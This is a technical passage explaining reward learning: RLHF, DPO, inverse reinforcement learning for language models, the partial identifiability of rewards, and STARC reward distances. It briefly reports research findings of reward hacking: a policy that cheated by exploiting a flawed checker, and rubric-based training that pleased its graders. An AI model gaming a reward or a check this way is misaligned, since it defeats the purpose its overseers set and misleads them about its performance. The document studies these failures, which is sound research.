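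On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained from 700 human judgements did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgements each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Teaching the backflip took 900 judgements, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, but there was no reward function to compare the result against.

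"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Early comparisons cover only what an untrained agent does, so a reward fitted to them can miss what becomes important later in training.

### RLHF, from comparisons to a trained policy

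OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company applied the method to GPT-3, producing the InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and proceeded as follows:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, learned to predict these preferences by minimising the loss above.
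3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to score well on the reward model. This step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels.

Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_0$ for the model at the end of step 1, the third step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term is the penalty for leaving the starting model. It is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers the starting model would rarely give. The reward model learned mostly from answers close to the starting model's, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable, and an unrestrained policy would seek out the answers it overrates. The penalty also helps to keep the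 answers varied.

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and is unrelated to the rater's reliability. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI also tested whether its reward models had only memorised the tastes of particular people. The reward models predicted the judgements of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the rewards carried over to similar raters. However, OpenAI had selected and instructed its raters, and even they agreed with one another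 on only about 73% of pairs of answers.

### The reward inside a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. For any reward, consider the policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the RLHF objective gives, for each prompt,

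$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the best policy. It has the same exponential form as the maximum causal entropy policy, with the starting model's probabilities in place of equal chances. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

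Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels. What remains of the reward depends only on the policy. If we call it $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$, the loss becomes

$$L(\pi) = -\sum\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss by ordinary supervised training. The policy still contains a reward, $\hat r$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. In the example with two answers and $\beta = 1$, a policy that has raised one answer's probability from 50% to 73% has implicit rewards of 0.38 for that answer and −0.62 for the other. The gap of 1 is right, but both rewards are 0.62 below the reward model's because they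 omit $\log Z(x)$.

More of such data would not recover the missing term, because any function $f(x)$ of the prompt that we add to the reward cancels in every comparison between answers to that prompt. Adding $f(x)$ doesn't change the best policy either, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of rewards that differ only in this way includes one of the implicit form, so DPO can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can.

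This is harmless for a chatbot, since it never chooses its prompts, but it matters more when the goal is to learn values. A reward learned this way can rank two answers to a patient's question, or two answers to a question about commas, but it contains no information about which conversation matters more. Comparing trajectories that start from different situations would provide some of that information, though other ambiguities would remain.

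In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from RLHF. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) survey later work in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* and conclude that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can outperform DPO with careful tuning, but that DPO is more stable and easier to run.

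### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

Comparisons and demonstrations both turn out to be cases of a more general model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory, a course of behaviour that a reward function can score. The person then chooses in the Boltzmann way:

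$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

| What the person does | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The preferred clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have followed | The trajectory they followed |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
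| Presses the off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | The robot standing still from then on |

In this model, a press of the off switch is a comparison between the robot's plan and standing still. Suppose a robot in room B is about to spend three steps in A. If the person values B by 1 more than A per step, and $\beta = 1$, they press the switch with probability 95%. If they don't care about the rooms, the probability is 50%. A press is therefore evidence that they prefer B, because it is 1.9 times as likely under that preference as under indifference.

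A demonstration of the same length gives stronger evidence. Someone who starts in A can follow eight different three-step trajectories. The chance that they go to B and stay there is 39% if they prefer B and 12.5% if they are indifferent, so the evidence favours a preference for B over indifference by 3.1 to 1. But this inference requires the observer to know which options the person had. If the person was in B all along with the door locked, they could only stay there, and an observer who assumes they had eight options will infer a preference without evidence. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every kind of feedback where nobody lists the options.

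A machine can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided each depends only on the reward and not on the others. It can also use the model to work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when the machine knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning its estimate of the reward. RLHF also uses demonstrations before comparisons, but it imitates the demonstrations rather than inferring a reward from them.

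### How RLHF and IRL differ

Reward modelling in RLHF and maximum-likelihood IRL therefore both infer a reward using the same exponential model of choice. For this reason, Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF and DPO as forms of IRL. A narrower definition limits IRL to learning from behaviour, where the option sets differ from those in RLHF, and this difference has practical consequences.

IRL infers a reward from what people do, while RLHF infers it from their judgements of what a machine has done. Raters can reward behaviour that no person can perform, such as the backflip, but they can be wrong about anything they were not shown.

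IRL also requires more knowledge of the environment than learning from comparisons does. The denominator of the choice formula covers everything the person could have done, so the observer needs the transition function to work out where each alternative would have led. In a comparison, the rater sees both options and the denominator has only two terms. Fitting the reward then requires no model of the environment, though training a policy on that reward still requires an environment or a simulator.

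With text, most of this difference disappears. Sun and van der Schaar describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text, so it is known exactly and involves no chance. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the denominator directly.

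Skalse favours IRL partly because records of behaviour are plentiful. This helps less with language models, because existing text includes mistakes that a designer doesn't want copied. Commissioning good answers is expensive, and Sun and van der Schaar note that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. OpenAI's rankings covered about two and a half times as many prompts as its demonstrations.

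### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Fine-tuning a model on reference answers trains it to imitate them. Several recent projects instead infer a reward from those answers and train the model, or policy, on that reward. Most use an adversarial method to avoid the infeasible sum over all possible answers. A judge model learns to distinguish reference answers from the policy's, and the policy gets more reward when the judge rates its answers as more like the reference answers. The judge keeps learning as the policy improves.

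*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with checkable answers, but without using the checker to train its method. On multiplying four-digit numbers, the method reached 94.9% accuracy and training on the checker itself reached 93.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Imitating the same reference answers reached only 0.5%, because those answers did not show the intermediate steps. On a chemistry task, however, imitation reached 94.5% and the paper's method 81.6%, so inferring a reward is not always worth the extra effort.

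They also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants, a task for which no checker exists. Experts who saw a real abstract beside a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the best of three commercial models. The model was given only a title, so it wrote these convincing abstracts without any information about the research itself. The reward measured whether an abstract looked good but not whether it was true.

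Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the judge's score by a checkable reward, so that an answer has to be correct before its resemblance to human work counts. In bug fixing, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits as small as those of human programmers. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs. On a number puzzle where the model could cheat by exploiting a flawed checker, the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, whereas training on the checker alone produced a policy that cheated.

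In the bug-fixing experiment, the judge's score alone did not improve accuracy, which seems to conflict with Bou and colleagues' results. The size of the judge may explain some of the difference. Damani and colleagues started the judge and the policy from the same model. Bou and colleagues found that small judges stalled on harder tasks, but that a much larger one, with longer training, matched the checker.

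The adversarial method has a deeper problem as a way of learning values, because its reward stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones once training succeeds. A perfect judge gives an answer the probability $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$ of being a reference, where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the chances that the references and the policy produce it. Once the policy matches the references, this probability is one half for every answer, and a new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing. Real judges are imperfect, and in the multiplication task the scores still tracked the size of the errors after the judge's accuracy had fallen close to chance. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the final judge as a measure of what people want.

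Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward that people can inspect. It depends only on eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and on their squares and products. A model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the learned weighting mattered. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than people wrote the demonstrations, and another language model judged the results. The experiment shows that the method can recover a useful reward from a consistent demonstrator, but people may not be consistent.

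Language models can also infer rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write candidate reward functions as code, then keeps and varies those that best explain an expert's behaviour. The result is a program that people can read and test. *rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to learn rewards for individual steps in a chain of reasoning.

### Learned rewards beside checkable ones

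A learned reward only adds noise if a program can check the answer to every training task, which is the reason the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives for training no reward model. Learned rewards are still used for what a program can't check, which Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book describes as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a typical setup, which uses rule-based checks for code and logic and a reward model trained on preference pairs for open-ended tasks.

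Some developers write a list of criteria for each prompt and have a language model grade answers against it. This brings back the problem of writing the reward down. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't preferred the model from before training.

The link between a learned reward and human judgements can also be indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a final RLHF stage that used about 76,000 prompts from a public dataset and an existing open reward model, with no new human judgements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) even trains its reward model on synthetic judgements. In such cases the Bradley-Terry model, if used, describes comparisons made by another AI system, and whether the reward reflects what people want depends on how well that system learned it.

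## Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Several reward functions can fit the data equally well, however much data there is. This problem is called partial identifiability, or ambiguity, and it is why Ng and Russell's linear programme, GenPQR and DPO all settled part of the reward by assumption or left it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given the common kinds of data, and when the ambiguity matters. Skalse and Abate later extended the results for IRL.

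### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ of the reward. For demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person, $f(R)$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for $R$. For comparisons, $f(R)$ is the list of probabilities that a rater prefers one option to another. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes $f(R^*)$, and with unlimited data it converges to some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = f(R^*)$.

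The function $f$ therefore groups all possible rewards by the data they produce. The learner can use data to find the right group, but which reward it picks within that group depends on the algorithm, for example on its prior or its bias toward small rewards.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Let $g(R)$ be the thing somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in a group gives the same answer:

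$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

If $g$ is also a data source, the same condition means that $f$ is at least as informative as $g$. The condition always holds when $g$ can be computed from $f$, because two rewards that produce the same $f$ must then produce the same $g$. For instance, if Q-values are too ambiguous for some purpose, then so is any behaviour that depends on the reward only through its Q-values.

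### Four ways to change a reward

To describe the groups, Skalse and colleagues list the changes to a reward that a data source cannot detect. The most important is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\Phi(s').$$

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole history, each potential the agent receives cancels against the one it pays at the next step, and only the first payment remains:

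$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot control where it starts, so shaping cannot change which behaviour is best. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$.

Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average:

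$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big].$$

Suppose the door between the two rooms sticks, so that "move" works only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for failing averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for getting through and 4 for failing has the same average, although it rewards the opposite outcome. If the door always works, redistribution can change only the rewards for steps that never happen. The learned reward in the crossed-wires case differed from the true one only in the rewards for such steps.

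Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, $R_2 = cR_1$.

The broadest class consists of optimality-preserving transformations. $R_2$ is one of these if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. Here $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. Anyone constructing such a reward can choose $\Psi$ freely, and can make the suboptimal actions worse than the optimal ones by any amount. The other three changes are all special cases.

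### A shaped reward for the two rooms

If room A has a potential of 0, room B has a potential of 20, and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards change as follows.

| Step | True reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 19 |
| B to B | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |

Staying in B now loses 1 at every step, while staying in A loses nothing. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there. Starting from A, this policy earns 19 and then loses a discounted 9, for a total of 10, whereas staying in A earns 0. Starting from B, staying loses 10 in total, while leaving for good loses 20 and leaving once and returning to stay loses 11.

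In each room the better action is still worth 1 more than the worse one, so a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ still goes to B 73% of the time. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, the best policy now earns 0 instead of 10. Never moving and always moving each earn −5 instead of 5, and going to A and staying there earns −10 instead of 0. Every policy earns 10 less, which is the average potential of the two starting rooms, so their ranking stays the same.

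The true reward describes someone who likes being in B, while the shaped reward describes someone who finds B slightly unpleasant but loves arriving there and hates leaving. An observer cannot tell these two people apart by what they do in these rooms. If they could choose their starting room, the first would be indifferent and the second would much prefer A, but the environment doesn't offer that choice.

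This ambiguity is harmless for a machine that only has to act well in the same two rooms, but it matters to someone who reads the learned reward to find out whether the person likes being in B. The answer is also a function $g$ of the reward, and it varies among rewards in the same group.

GenPQR's different answers for the two rooms belonged to this group. The assumption that "stay" has zero reward produced the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 for B. The log-policy reward was the true reward minus about 1.31 at every step.

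*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), a study of robot learning, notes that demonstrations show which actions someone prefers in a state but not how good the state is overall. The paper also warns that adding a number to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change which actions are preferred, but adding it to the state's rewards may. If every step that begins in A earned an extra 5, staying in A forever would be worth 50, and the agent would never go to B. Shaping avoids this because it subtracts, when the agent leaves a state, the reward it added when the agent entered.

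### What noisy behaviour settles

Skalse and colleagues prove that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The maximum causal entropy policy leaves exactly the same ambiguity. The proof takes two steps, and the first is to rearrange the definition of the Q-function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')\big] = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(S')\big].$$

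The full set of Q-values therefore determines the average reward of every action. It leaves open only how that average divides among the outcomes, and redistribution arises from this ambiguity.

The second step is to ask how much of the Q-function the behaviour reveals. Under the Boltzmann model,

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)},$$

so choices reveal the differences between actions in the same state, but not the overall level of the state. If two rewards produce the same policy, their Q-values can differ only by some number for each state. Call it $\Phi(s)$, so that $Q_2^*(s,a) = Q_1^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The value of each state then falls by the same number, and the first equation gives

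$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(s,a,S') + \gamma\Phi(S') - \Phi(s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average of a shaped reward. The same argument applies to maximum causal entropy, with soft Q-values and soft state values.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result for dynamic discrete choice is essentially the same: any two utility functions that lead to the same choice probabilities differ by a potential. Earlier work on IRL let the reward depend only on the state and action, so the question of redistribution did not arise.

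Skalse and Abate prove a second theorem that shows why this ambiguity is often acceptable. Two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. These changes preserve the ordering because shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected total, redistribution leaves the totals unchanged, and positive scaling multiplies them all by the same number.

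For the other direction, we can write a policy's expected total as a weighted sum of the rewards for individual steps, where each weight is the average discounted number of times the policy takes that step. Two rewards can rank all policies the same way only if the totals under one are a positive multiple of the totals under the other, plus a constant. The multiple comes from positive scaling, and the constant from shaping and redistribution, which are the only changes to the reward that add the same amount to every policy's total. If every state is reachable, two rewards that rank policies the same way for one set of starting probabilities also do so for all others.

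Together, the two theorems show that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator determines the full ordering of policies. This is true even if $\beta$ is unknown, because that adds only positive scaling to the ambiguity, which does not change the ordering. The result assumes that the demonstrator follows the model, and it covers only the environment and discount factor in which the learner observed the demonstrator. It may not hold if the environment later changes, as in the crossed-wires case.

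### What optimal behaviour leaves open

An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. The rewards that remain possible all have the same optimal policies, but they can rank the other policies differently unless the environment has only one state and two actions.

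Suppose we alter the true reward in the two rooms so that leaving B gives −99 instead of 0. An optimal person never leaves B, so they behave the same under both rewards. But under the true reward, always moving earns 5 on average, which is better than the 0 for going to A and staying there. Under the altered reward, always moving earns −490, far worse than the −49.5 for going to A and staying there. A machine that learned the altered reward would do no harm if it found the best policy, but reinforcement learning often fails to find it, and the machine would then rank imperfect policies wrongly.

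A Boltzmann-rational person would leave B 27% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the altered one, so their behavior would distinguish the two. Their mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much reward each mistake would lose. Someone who made mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the consequences would reveal no more about the reward than an optimal person.

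The theorem for optimal behaviour also assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Without this assumption, the zero reward would again fit any behaviour. But if the demonstrator always picks the same one of two equally good actions, the observer will wrongly conclude that the other is worse. Skalse and colleagues regard this as a mild error, because the learned reward still doesn't make any bad action optimal.

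Trajectories can reveal less about a person's reward than their whole policy does, because they show only what the person does in the states they visit. An optimal person who starts in B never goes to A, so an observer learns only that going to A is not worth it, and not what the person would do there. A noisy person eventually visits every state they can reach, so their trajectories lack information only about the rewards for steps they can never take.

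### What comparisons of trajectories settle

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than any of these kinds of behaviour. If raters follow the Boltzmann model and compare clips of every length, Skalse and colleagues show that they fix the exact reward of every possible step. To find it, compare a one-step clip with an empty clip, which has a total of zero. If raters prefer the step with probability $p$, then

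$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Comparisons of short clips easily distinguish the shaped two-room reward from the true one. Raters prefer one step of staying in B to one step of staying in A 73% of the time under the true reward, but only 27% of the time under the shaped reward. Shaping adds $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward of a clip with $n$ steps, and in a short clip the potential of the final state still affects that total.

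It is hard to say what an empty clip would mean to a rater, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clip length is limited. But if all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes each clip's total by the same amount, so comparing clips cannot reveal the constant.

Whole trajectories never end in this theory, so the potential of the final state disappears and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes to steps that the agent can never reach. If the agent can start in either room, these comparisons rule out the shaped reward. Under the true reward, starting in A and going to B is worth the same as starting in B and staying there, so raters choose each half the time, but under the shaped reward they would nearly always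 choose the first. If every trajectory starts in A, raters would make the same choices with the same probabilities under both rewards.

The theorem requires raters to compare trajectories with different starting states. In RLHF for language models, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own potential, which is the term that cancelled in DPO.

With perfectly consistent raters, the observer learns only which trajectory is better, not by how much. Suppose a task consists of one choice between a safe option that earns 1 and a gamble that earns either 3 or 0 with equal chances. The gamble is better because it earns 1.5 on average. If the prize were 1.5, the gamble would earn only 0.75 on average and the safe option would be better. In both cases, a consistent rater ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above nothing, so the observer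 can't tell which option is better. A noisy rater prefers the prize to the safe outcome 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, and the observer can use these frequencies to work out which option is better.

The environment determines how precisely noiseless comparisons of clips can identify the reward. In the worst case, they cannot rule out any change that preserves the order of the rewards for individual steps and keeps zero at zero. In the best case, they identify the reward up to positive scaling, except on impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues give an example of the best case with a single state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and a discount factor of 0.9. A rater is indifferent between taking the second action once and the first action twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, the 2023 paper proves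 only a lower bound on the ambiguity.

Choices between gambles over whole trajectories, such as between the safe option and the gamble above, also give information about the size of rewards. Like noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, these choices cannot determine the same shaping or the rewards on unreachable steps. They also cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive constant. This follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences between gambles determine utility except for its unit and zero point.

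The advantage of noisy raters depends on unlimited data and on noise of exactly the assumed form. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 19 between two options implies one mistake in about 180 million comparisons, and a gap of 20 implies one in about 490 million, so no real dataset could distinguish the two gaps.

### Which data is more informative

The table lists the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data when every state is reachable and the model of the person is correct.

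| Data | Changes it cannot detect | What it fixes in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Policy ordering |
| Exact totals of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every starting state; rewards for impossible steps | Policy ordering |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards for impossible steps | Policy ordering |
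| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | As in the row above, plus positive scaling | Policy ordering |
| Exact Q-values | Redistribution | Policy ordering |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behaviour | Any shaping; redistribution | Policy ordering |
| Optimal behaviour | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Optimal policies only |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Depends on the environment | In some environments, not even the optimal policies |

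Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are strictly more informative than noisy demonstrations. In the sticking door example, a demonstrator's choice to try the door depends only on the average reward of trying, but a rater can compare a successful attempt with a failed one. The theorems do not describe how quickly each source approaches its limit, so they do not show that designers should always prefer comparisons.

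Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked by ambiguity, because each rules out rewards that the other does not. Exact Q-values would distinguish the shaped two-room reward from the true one, since staying in B is worth 10 under the true reward and −10 under the shaped one. They would not show which outcome at the sticking door the person wants. If every trajectory starts in A, exact totals would show which outcome the person wants but would not distinguish the shaped reward from the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. They also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments.

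Nearly every source in the table is sufficient to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, with noiseless comparisons the main exception. Partial identifiability is therefore a smaller obstacle to IRL than the number of fitting rewards might suggest, at least while the environment stays the same.

### Narrower rewards and continuous worlds

An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward has a simple form. If the reward depends only on the state and action, next-state redistribution disappears. Some shaping always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that form.

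If the reward depends only on the room in which a step ends, the shaped two-room reward is impossible, because it gives 19 for one step into B and −1 for another. The reward is then determined up to an added constant, which is why the 100 choices gave a definite estimate of the gap $r_B - r_A$. This assumption, rather than the data, ruled out the alternatives. If the person actually loves arriving in B but dislikes being there, the estimate is wrong even though it fits their choices perfectly.

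Rewards that depend only on the present state are sometimes more ambiguous than this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states that the ambiguity is this small exactly when only a constant potential makes $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$ the same for every action in a state. The two rooms meet this condition, but a building where every route passes through the same hallway at the same times does not, because someone's choice of route cannot show whether they like the hallway.

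The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover worlds with finitely many states and actions, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result for maximum causal entropy behaviour to continuous states and actions. Their extension covers tasks of fixed length with rewards that depend on state, action and time. Demonstrations again determine the reward up to potential shaping, except on a set of steps that has probability zero under the demonstrator's policy.

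For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also show how to find the combinations of weights that no amount of data can determine. These are the directions in which the learning objective has zero curvature, so moving the weights along them does not change the predicted behaviour. These directions do not depend on the true weights, so an analyst who knows the environment can find them before collecting any demonstrations. In a fixed-length version of the two rooms, with one weight for steps that end in A and another for steps that end in B, the only such direction raises both weights equally.

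## From errors in the reward to errors in behaviour

With unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, most kinds of evidence are enough to recover how the true reward ranks policies. Real data are limited, so a learned reward will be at least slightly wrong, and a designer needs to know how much true reward an agent can lose by pursuing it. The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this takes a lot of computing, and that a bad result may be due to failed training rather than a wrong reward. They propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly. Outside benchmarks nobody has the true reward to measure against, but it may still be possible to prove that a learning method gets within some distance of it. Such a proof is useful only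 if an agent pursuing a reward within that distance would lose little true reward.

### Why ordinary distance misleads

The L2 distance, the obvious measure of the difference between two rewards, is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. To compute it, we square the difference in reward at every step, add up the squares and take the root. In the two rooms, counting only the four steps that can happen, the true reward is 1.4 away from its double and 27 away from the shaped reward that gives 19 for moving into B and −20 for leaving it, although all three rank all policies the same way. But if we divide the true reward by 100, the result is only 0.03 away from its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. An agent trained on the negative would go to A and stay there.

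### The STARC distance in three steps

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, constructed a family of distances that ignore exactly those changes to a reward that leave the policy ordering alone. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and next-state redistribution. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and replace the reward with
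$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$
The average over next states removes redistribution, and the values of the fixed policy cancel any potential.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes positive scaling. If every reward is now zero, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

In the two rooms, an agent that acts at random ends half its steps in B, so under the true reward each room is worth 5 to it. Moving from A to B then gets a standardised reward of 1 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward, A is still worth 5 but B is worth −15, and the same step gets 19 − 5 − 13.5 = 0.5. The standardised rewards for the other three steps also match, so the STARC distance between the true and shaped rewards is 0.

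The standard version, which Skalse and Abate use, differs slightly in the first step. It replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest L2 norm among those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. It then takes half the L2 distance between the normalised rewards, so the result runs from 0 for the same policy ordering to 1 for the opposite one. This distance equals the sine of half the angle between the normalised rewards, treated as vectors, so rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart.

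### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of another. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the learned one, and suppose that somebody replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that does at least as well under the learned reward. For every STARC distance $d$, Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2).$$

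The bracket is the true range, the gap between the best and worst totals any policy can earn. They also prove that, for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind loses at least $L$ times the true range times the distance. The constants $U$ and $L$ are positive and depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

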